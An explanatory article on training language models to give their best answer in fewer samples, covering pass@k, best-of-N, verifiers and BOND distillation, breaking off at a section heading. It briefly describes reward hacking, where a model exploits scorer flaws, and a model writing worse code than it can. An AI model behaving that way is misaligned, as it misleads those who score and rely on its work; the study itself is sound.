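# Training language models to give their best answer in fewer samples

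## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that continues text. It picks each piece of the continuation partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next. On hard questions, a model will often fail on most tries but succeed at least once in a hundred. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* using Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems when given one try at each, and 70.2% at least once when given 100 tries at each.

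The proposal is to train a language model so that it needs fewer samples to give its best answer. If the right answer already turns up in one sample out of a hundred, more training might make it turn up in one out of five, or nine out of ten. The proposal uses alignment training, which here means any training after pretraining that steers a model's outputs towards what people want. Pretraining is the initial phase in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. The base model is the model before the training under discussion, and a prompt is one question or task given to a model.

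### Why repeated tries differ

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and each try is a draw from that distribution. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

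Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations only 20 tokens long. Many differently worded answers can be correct, and the sum of their probabilities is p, the chance that one try succeeds. One unlucky token early in a program or proof can change what follows, so two tries may have little in common after the first few lines. Hydari and Iqbal also identify causes of variation outside the sampling, such as the way a provider's servers group requests together. The formulas below ignore these causes and treat tries as independent draws with the same p.

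Temperature controls how random the draws are. The decoder divides every score by the temperature T before converting scores to probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1 and about 148 times as likely at T = 0.2. Higher temperatures suit larger numbers of samples. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

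Lowering the sampling temperature requires no training, but it only makes the model's most likely tokens more likely at each step. If the correct answer comes up in one of every 200 samples, the most likely answer is usually a different one.

### Pass rates, verifiers and reward models

Three of the Codex problems serve as a running example. The first asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The second asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The third and hardest asks for a function that undoes a simple cipher, which shuffles letters in groups of three. Chen and colleagues report that a single try by the largest Codex model passes the first with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.17 and the third with probability 0.005.

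Code "passes" here if it produces the expected results on its unit tests, which are small checks that run the code on chosen inputs. Unit tests and proof checkers are both verifiers, meaning procedures that decide whether an answer is correct.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single try is correct, averaged over prompts. For these three problems it is 0.36. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is correct, also averaged over prompts. For a single problem where each try has chance p of being correct, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. Ten tries give the three problems chances of almost 1, 0.84 and 0.05, so pass@10 is 0.63. Pass@100 is 0.80. With real models nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger batch of samples. Coverage is the share of prompts that a model actually solves at least once within a stated number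 of samples.

Putting the average, 0.36, straight into the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.99, which is far too high because extra tries do little for the cipher problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) notes that this shortcut never underestimates pass@k. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@100, and neither score is much use for predicting the other. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of capability.

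Pass@k also assumes that someone can spot the correct answer among the k samples. The practical procedure is best-of-N, which draws N samples, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. With a perfect verifier as the scorer, best-of-N succeeds exactly when at least one sample is correct. Often there is no verifier, and the scorer is a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as a substitute for human judgement. A reward model can score a wrong answer above a correct one, so best-of-N can return a wrong answer even when one of the samples is correct.

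Drawing many samples helps much less without a good way to choose among them. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, which solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they picked a sample that passed the unit tests, but only 44.5% when they picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. Choosing by log-probability therefore missed about five-sixths of the possible gain. A model that gets the answer right the first time doesn't need a way to choose, which is probably the best practical argument for the proposal when checking is hard.

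### How many tries a success costs

Suppose a user wants a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, and this has to fall to 0.05 or below. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The user needs 299 samples at p = 0.01, 14 at p = 0.2, and 2 at p = 0.9. The Codex cipher problem, at p = 0.005, takes 598. For small p, the number of samples is roughly 3/p, so doubling p halves it.

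A smaller gain in pass@1 can save more samples. Training that raises a problem's pass@1 from 0.2 to 0.9 saves 12 samples, while training that raises it from 0.01 to 0.2 saves 285. Someone who draws a hundred samples per question should usually prefer the second improvement, even though the first adds more to pass@1.

### The main kinds of alignment training

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those answers more probable. It uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. The examples can come from people, a stronger model, or the model's own better samples.

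In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, let the language model write answers, and make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

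Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier. The model writes answers, the verifier gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one, and training raises the average reward. Because the rewards are 0 or 1, this average equals pass@1, so ordinary RLVR trains the model to answer correctly in a single try.

RLHF, and sometimes RLVR, adds a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the training objective becomes

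average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where the reference model is usually the model at the start of this stage and β sets the price of moving. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, give the two usual reasons for the penalty: it limits how much the model forgets, and it limits reward hacking, where the model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer.

This objective has an exact solution. The best possible trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With a 0-or-1 reward and β = 0.25, the odds of a correct answer increase about 55-fold. The cipher problem would rise from 0.005 to about 0.22 and the odd-numbers problem from 0.17 to 0.92. An answer with probability zero would stay at zero. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time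 scaling, and diffusion guidance*, show that a "soft" best-of-N, which chooses among the samples at random but favours high scores, approaches this same distribution as N grows, provided the reward is accurate and bounded. In theory, then, training can replace sampling, but real training only approximates the exact solution, which causes problems.

### One sample or several

The proposal can be read in two ways. On the single-sample reading, the aim is to make one draw as good as the best of many. Sessa and colleagues state nearly the same aim, training a model to imitate the output of best-of-N while drawing only one sample. On the small-set reading, the user still draws several samples, and the aim is to make it likelier that a good answer is among them. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue for this kind of training in *InfAlign*. They show that the standard objective is not the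 right one for models deployed with best-of-N, which developers commonly train as if users will take the first answer.

For a single prompt with right and wrong answers, the two aims don't compete, because anything that raises p raises both pass@1 and pass@k. According to Barakat and colleagues, the conflict arises between prompts. All prompts share the same parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another, and the two aims weight prompts differently. Training for pass@k multiplies each prompt's contribution to the update by k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 10, that weight is about 9.6 for the cipher problem, 1.9 for the odd-numbers problem and 0.00000001 for the list problem. Training for pass@10 therefore does almost nothing to preserve accuracy on the easy list problem, where ten tries will almost certainly include a right answer anyway.

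The reverse also happens. If the chance of solving the cipher problem in one try falls from 0.005 to zero, pass@1 over the three problems drops by less than 0.002, while pass@100 drops by 0.13. Training for pass@1 therefore puts little weight on preserving rare successes. The table compares Codex's actual chances of solving each problem with two hypothetical outcomes of further training.

| | Add 1 to list | Sum odd numbers | Undo cipher | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
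|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Invented: better for many tries | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Invented: better for one try | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Cases similar to the bottom row occur in practice. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that within 128 tries, a base model with 31 billion parameters solved over 85% of a set of online shopping tasks, while its post-trained version solved 56%.

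Which aim matters more depends on the use. Barakat and colleagues list reasons to protect pass@1 even where retries are possible: tight limits on time and cost, and prompts with no reliable verifier. Pass@1 matters less to a mathematician with a proof checker and a large computing budget.

### Correct answers and best answers

Pass@k applies to tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Many other tasks are scored by degree, since one summary can be better than another and a program that passes its tests can still be slow. For these tasks, the counterpart of pass@k is max@k, the expected score of the best of k samples.

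In best-of-N, the "best" answer is the one the scorer rates highest among the N sampled. A far better answer may exist that the model would almost never write. The samples-needed formula still applies if one sets a threshold, such as the top 1% of the answers the model produces. A 95% chance of including at least one of those answers requires 299 samples. However, the top 1% of a weak model's essays may all be mediocre.

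With grades, doing well on one try can also conflict with doing well on several, even on a single prompt. For example, one model might score 0.6 every time, while another has an 80% chance of scoring 0.2 and a 20% chance of scoring 1.0 on each try. The first is better for one try, averaging 0.6 against 0.36, but the second is better for the best of ten, averaging 0.91 against 0.6. This conflict can arise without shared parameters because max@k, unlike the average, rewards spread.

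### Why the gap can count as misalignment

Training a model to give its best answer in fewer samples would make it cheaper to use, but Chen and colleagues give a reason to count it as alignment work too. Informally, they call a system misaligned if it is "capable" of doing what people want but "chooses" not to (the quotation marks are theirs), and incompetent if it lacks the ability. More precisely, they call a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. They count a model as capable of something if rewording the prompt, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, can get the model to do it. By this standard, a fully aligned code model "would always write the best code it was capable of".

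Chen and colleagues placed three solved examples before each problem, either all correct or all with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The correct examples had shown that the model could do better, so the researchers concluded that it was misaligned.

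Extending the definition to repeated sampling works better for some problems than for others. It seems to fit well at p = 0.17, where the model writes working code about one time in six and the user wants working code every time. The fit is less certain at p = 0.005. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomical number of tries, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, and nobody would call that ability. The fine-tuning clause offers a way to settle such cases. If a modest amount of training raises p on the cipher problem to 0.5, the model was capable by this definition and its earlier failures were misalignment. If no such training works, those failures are better described as incompetence.

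Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the definition has problems. One is that users may want code to be short, readable and secure as well as to work, and a sample that passes the tests can be longer, less readable and less secure than one that narrowly fails. This hardly matters for a proof that a checker accepts or rejects, but when a model misses the top-scoring summary or piece of advice, the answer it gives may be worse only by the scorer's standards.

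## Measuring how much many attempts gain over one

Anyone training a model to need fewer samples should first measure how many it needs now by estimating pass@k for several values of k on the same prompts. They should then look at each prompt separately, because an average can hide what training could change.

### Estimating pass@k from a batch of samples

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to draw ten samples per prompt and count the prompts with at least one correct answer. Chen and colleagues warn that this result can vary a lot from batch to batch. They instead draw a larger number of samples, n, for each prompt, count the c correct ones, and compute

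pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those groups of k that contain only wrong answers. Averaging the result over prompts gives the benchmark score. For Codex they used n = 200 and values of k up to 100.

Suppose 2 of 20 samples are correct, and k is 5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five samples out of 20, and 8,568 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.447.

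Using c/n as the chance of success in the formula for a known p gives estimates that are too low on average. Here c/n = 0.1, so this shortcut gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the true p is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.410, and the shortcut is exactly right when c is 2. But c will often be 0, 1, 3 or 4, and over many batches of 20 the shortcut averages 0.378, while the formula with combinations averages 0.410.

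According to Chen and colleagues, some of the shortcut's error remains even when n is more than five times k. A model can therefore look better just because someone sampled it more.

A prompt with no correct samples gets an estimate of zero for every k, but its true chance of success may not be zero, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. On the Codex cipher problem, where p = 0.005, about 37% of batches of 200 samples would contain no correct answer. After 200 failures in a row, one can say little more than that p is probably below 1.5%.

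Extra samples per prompt also cannot replace extra prompts. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and got an average success rate of 0.48. This average had a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.073 as an estimate for similar tasks in general. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 0.025, which is far too small.

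The measured gain also depends on the sampling temperature. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the same 164 programming problems used to test Codex. It solved 58.5% when the decoder always took the most likely token, but only 31.8% per attempt at temperature 1. Comparing that 31.8% with a pass@100 would overstate how much training could gain, because always taking the most likely token already recovers about 27 points.

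Other models do worse at low temperatures. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several models ten times each on 500 real software issues. DeepSWE-preview, a model specialised for such work, solved 34.4% of the issues per try at temperature 1 and 19.2% at temperature 0. Across all their set-ups, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a single run is not enough to measure a small gap reliably. The fairest baseline is probably pass@1 at the temperature that works best for a single sample, averaged over several runs.

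### How uneven difficulty shapes the curve

Suppose a model always succeeds on half its prompts and never on the other half. Its pass@k is 0.5 for every k. A model that succeeds half the time on every prompt also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@10 is 0.999. A model whose success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 falls between these extremes, with a pass@k of k/(k + 1).

| Chance of success per try | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
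|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on half the prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 |

Recent models also differ in how much they gain from extra attempts. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave eleven AI agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools) four attempts at each of 250 tasks, which were to find and repair security flaws in open-source code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 64.2%, compared with 57.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With four attempts, DeepSeek was slightly ahead, at 73.6% to 72.8%. Retries can only help on tasks where a model's attempts include both successes and failures, and DeepSeek had 92 such tasks while GPT-6 Astra had 44.

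The spread of success chances across prompts determines the whole curve of average success against number of attempts. On a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Easy prompts are usually solved within a few attempts, so after k attempts, most of the remaining failures come from prompts where p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is not much above 1/k. How fast the average keeps improving therefore depends on how many very hard prompts there are.

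Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the exact relationship. If the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large k

−log(pass@k) is proportional to k^(−b).

They also proved that, under mild conditions, a curve of this form occurs only with that density near zero. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is nearly the share of prompts still unsolved. If success rates are spread evenly, b is 1, and four times as many samples cut that share to a quarter. If b is 0.5, more prompts have success rates near zero, and the same increase only halves the share.

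Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 competition maths problems attempted by the Pythia models, a family of small open research models. Each problem's curve fell exponentially, while the average followed the slower power law. They also forecast pass@k from a distribution fitted to the success rates of individual prompts. On synthetic data where the exponent b was known, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the average curve directly. The forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where a limited batch of samples provides the least information.

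### "Large Language Monkeys" and the limits of choosing

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues explained. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on two sets of maths word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contest problems. A fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, requires a model to fix real issues in open-source software, with the project's own tests as the verifier. They stopped at 250 attempts per issue on this task to limit the cost.

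On SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one sample and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The weakest models showed some of the largest increases. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on one maths set with 10,000 samples, though some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed the curve

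coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. Drawing this curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage at five samples, and they measured 29.6%. If the curve continued, reaching 80% would take roughly 24,000 samples per issue. The fit was not universal, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct departed from it clearly on formal proofs.

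These figures apply only if a verifier can find the correct sample. The maths word problems had no such verifier in practice, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: taking the most common one, taking the one with the highest reward-model score, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the harder maths set, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three levelled off at around 100 samples.

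Verifiers also make mistakes. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had flaky tests, which could give different verdicts on the same solution. More attempts make a false success more likely. If each wrong solution has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred wrong solutions will pass. Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing the issues with flaky tests, so those tests probably don't explain much of the rise to 56%.

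### Success on every attempt

Pass@k suits a user who can discard failed attempts. A company that lets a model issue refunds cannot do that, because a correct second attempt does not undo a wrong first one. For such uses, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

For one prompt, the probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A model that is right 90% of the time succeeds on all eight attempts with probability 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Raising p to 0.99 increases this to 0.92, while pass@8 hardly changes because it was already almost 1. A 95% chance that all eight succeed requires p to be about 0.994.

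If c of n samples are correct, C(c, k)/C(n, k) estimates the probability that k attempts are all correct. With 18 correct out of 20 and k = 8, the estimate is 0.35. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.9 for p in p^k gives 0.43. This shortcut overestimates the probability on average because p^k is convex in p.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on simulated customer service for a shop. It succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, and on all eight attempts for about 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts for only 2% of tasks (0.61^8). For a given pass@1, uneven difficulty lowers pass@k, but it raises the rate of success on all k attempts because the model succeeds on easy tasks nearly every time.

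Newer models still show large gaps in both directions. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The table includes one of those models alongside results from the software and security tests. The tasks and values of k differ between rows, so the useful comparison is across each row.

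| Model | Source | k | pass@1 | pass@k | All k succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 4 | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 4 | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% |
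| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 4 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% |

Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 78% of the business tasks. That leaves a lot of room for training to make it more consistent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1 on those tasks, 66.5%, and succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of them.

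A high pass@k can make a model look more dependable than it is. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a test on engineering simulations, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. That test had only 17 tasks, but in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores on the first measure were two to three times those on the second.

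### Never sampled, not picked out, or sampled rarely

A user may not get a correct answer because the model never samples one, samples one that nothing picks out from the rest, or samples one too rarely. Training the answering model helps to a different degree in each case.

All eight Pythia models scored zero on the programming contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in pretraining. When none of a model's samples is correct, training that rewards its own correct answers has nothing to reward, so any improvement on that problem has to come from training on other problems or from correct answers supplied from outside. A larger batch of samples might still contain a success.

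When the samples include correct answers but nothing picks them out, the most direct remedy is a better verifier or reward model. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.4, and other wrong answers share the rest. Ten samples will include the right answer 97% of the time, but a vote among a thousand samples will almost always return the most common wrong answer. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that voting can fail this way no matter how many samples are drawn, even when a perfectly accurate reward model weights the votes.

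In the worst case, best-of-N with an imperfect reward model performs worse as N grows, because every extra sample is another chance to draw a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. Di and colleagues propose discarding answers that appear too rarely and choosing the highest-scoring of the rest. This beat both voting and best-of-N in their maths experiments.

Training the answering model can still help indirectly. If it raised the probability of the right answer in the example from 0.3 to 0.5 and cut that of the leading wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.3, a vote over a thousand samples would almost always be right.

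Good answers that the model rarely samples are the natural target for training, since the model already produces them and training only has to make them more likely. Brown and colleagues found maths problems where at most 1% of samples were correct, so there can be a lot to gain.

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. Its average success rate on a single attempt rose from about 52% to 61%. The difference in pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, was no longer statistically significant by k = 5, and at k = 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The rate of success on all k attempts improved more noticeably. We would expect this pattern if training mainly made occasional successes more frequent, but pass@20 was already 89% before training, so it had limited room to grow.

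Milletarì and Kundu stress that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor bounds performance after training. For example, a prompt with p = 0.01 has a pass@20 of only 0.18, but training might still raise its pass@1 to 0.9. A high pass@20 also does not guarantee that a given training method will turn occasional successes into regular ones.

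## Training a model to imitate the best of its own samples

When a model occasionally gives good answers, the simplest way to make them more common is to collect them and train on them. Developers draw N answers to each prompt, score them, keep the best, and fine-tune the model on those. They can then repeat these steps with the improved model. Besides the model and some prompts, they need only a verifier or a reward model to score the answers.

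### Keeping the good samples

If the scorer is a verifier, developers can keep every answer that passes. STaR and RFT, two early methods for training models to reason, work this way, as Dai and Du explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026). When the process is repeated, researchers often call it expert iteration. The answers that pass are samples from the model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. A model that fitted this distribution perfectly would always answer correctly.

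Dai and Du also point out that if developers draw the same number of samples for every prompt and pool the ones that pass, easy prompts dominate the training set. With 100 samples for each of the three Codex problems, the pool would contain about 90 correct answers to the list problem, 17 to the odd-numbers problem and an average of 0.5 to the cipher problem. Keeping at most one answer per prompt evens this out, but 61% of batches of 100 samples would still have no correct answer to the cipher problem.

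If the scorer is a reward model, it gives each answer a score rather than a pass or fail, so developers keep the top-scoring answer. Meta did this when training Llama 2, its 2023 family of open-weight models (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, 2024). The potential gain depends on how far the best sample exceeds a typical one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 samples is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2.

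### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Best-of-N has its own probability distribution over answers, and this is what the training tries to reproduce. To derive it, take an answer y and suppose that no two different answers have the same score. Let A be the chance that a fresh sample scores no higher than y, and B the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y or something worse if all N samples score no higher than y, which has probability A^N. It returns something worse than y with probability B^N. The chance that it returns y itself is therefore

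A^N − B^N.

Sessa and colleagues prove an equivalent formula in their work on BOND. When each individual answer is very improbable, A and B are almost the same number. Call it q, the answer's quantile. The formula then becomes

original probability × N × q^(N−1).

With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely as before, and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely. An answer of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Answers below roughly the 83rd percentile become less likely.

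The KL divergence from the original model is the average of ln(N × q^(N−1)) over the answers that best-of-N returns. The average of ln q over those answers is −1/N, so the divergence is

ln N − (N−1)/N.

This is 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms) at N = 16 and only 5.9 nats at N = 1,000.

Gui and colleagues measured the benefit by the win rate, which is how often an answer scores higher than a single sample from the original model. Best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N+1). They worked out the highest win rate that any distribution could reach at the same KL divergence, and best-of-N always came within one percentage point of it. By this measure, best-of-N is an excellent target to imitate, assuming the scores are correct.

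| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate over one original sample | Success rate if p = 0.1 and the verifier is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 34% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 57% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 81% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 99.9% |

The last column shows how demanding the target is. A model that solves a problem on one try in ten would have to solve it on eight tries in ten to match best-of-16 with a single sample. (The KL divergence in this case is 1.42 nats, less than in the table, because a verifier gives many answers the same score.)

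A larger N can also amplify the scorer's errors, so *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a cautious estimate of the true improvement to choose N.

### How BOND trains towards this distribution

BOND stands for best-of-N distillation. It trains a model to imitate a procedure that uses the model's own samples, whereas "distillation" usually means training one model to imitate another.

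Sessa and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective that RLHF uses. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). If the reward is ln q, where q is the answer's quantile, and β is 1/(N−1), the multiplier is q^(N−1), which gives the best-of-N distribution. Imitating best-of-16 is therefore equivalent to RLHF with ln q as the reward and β = 1/15.

This reward depends only on how answers rank, so rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change it. It also rises steeply at the bottom of the ranking and slowly at the top. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so training puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on finding excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make reward hacking harder.

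To estimate q for each answer during training, BOND draws several answers to the same prompt from the reference model and counts the share that score no higher. This estimate is crude when N is large. With 16 comparison samples, an answer that beats 15 of them gets an estimate of 0.94, and one that beats all 16 gets 1. Raised to the 15th power, these become 0.38 and 1, so a single comparison changes the answer's target probability by a factor of 2.6. Sessa and colleagues also trained a second language model to predict the quantile, and it worked about as well as counting.

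The next choice is how to measure the distance between the model and its target, because KL divergence gives different results in its two directions:

- The forward divergence, KL(best-of-N ‖ model), is large when the model rarely gives the answers that best-of-N returns. Minimising it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-N samples. A model that can't match the target exactly tends to spread its probability too widely, and some of it ends up on poor answers.
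- The backward divergence, KL(model ‖ best-of-N), is large when the model gives answers that best-of-N would rarely return. Minimising it requires reinforcement learning with the log-quantile reward. The model then avoids poor answers but may drop good ones too, and in bad cases it collapses onto a few outputs.

BOND minimises a weighted sum of the forward and backward divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence. Sessa and colleagues tested this on XSum, a summarisation task, using T5, an older Google language model, and a reward model that checks whether the summary follows from the article. They estimated quantiles from 16 samples per prompt and set N to 8. Weighting the two divergences equally reduced both, while training on either one alone left the other higher. Equal weighting also raised the average log-quantile about as much as training on the backward divergence alone, and both methods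 raised it more than fine-tuning on best-of-8 samples did. The pattern was the same for N = 4 and N = 16.

### Why repeated best-of-2 adds up

Best-of-N with a large N takes a lot of compute to sample and is hard to estimate, but developers can reach it by repeating best-of-2. Under best-of-2, the chance of getting an answer at or below quantile q is q², since both samples have to fall there. If a model learns this distribution exactly and developers then apply best-of-2 to the new model, the chance becomes q² × q², or q⁴, the same as under best-of-4 with the original model. Each round doubles N, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

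The same arithmetic applies when users draw several samples from the trained model. If that model perfectly imitates the best of 16 samples from the original, the best of 4 of its samples is as good as the best of 64 from the original. Real training is not exact, so each round also starts with the errors of the one before.

On XSum, Sessa and colleagues compared training a model to imitate best-of-N sampling for a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16 against repeated rounds of imitating best-of-2 or best-of-4, in which the current model became the starting point every 1,000 steps. With a fixed N, the reward levelled off, soonest for the smallest N. The repeated version kept improving, and for a given KL divergence from the original model it did about as well as the fixed versions.

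The practical algorithm, J-BOND, reduces the sampling to three answers per prompt at each step. One comes from the model in training and two come from an "anchor", a slowly changing copy of it. The algorithm fine-tunes the model on the better of the two anchor answers. It also gives the model's own answer a reward of −ln 16 if that answer scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise. The value −ln 16 makes the average reward for an answer of median quality equal to its log-quantile, ln 0.5. Such an answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5.

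In the main runs, the anchor's parameters moved 2% of the way towards the current model's at every step. Sessa and colleagues used Gemma 7B, one of Google's open-weight models, to compare this with replacing the anchor outright every 50 steps. Both versions gained reward at the same rate, but the gradual one stayed much closer to the original model. They then compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at four strengths of KL penalty from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND earned more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four strengths, and it didn't require choosing a penalty strength in advance.

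Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 did better than Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety and on following instructions. This shows that the method works in production, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much J-BOND contributed.

### What BoNBoN, variational best-of-N and WIND change

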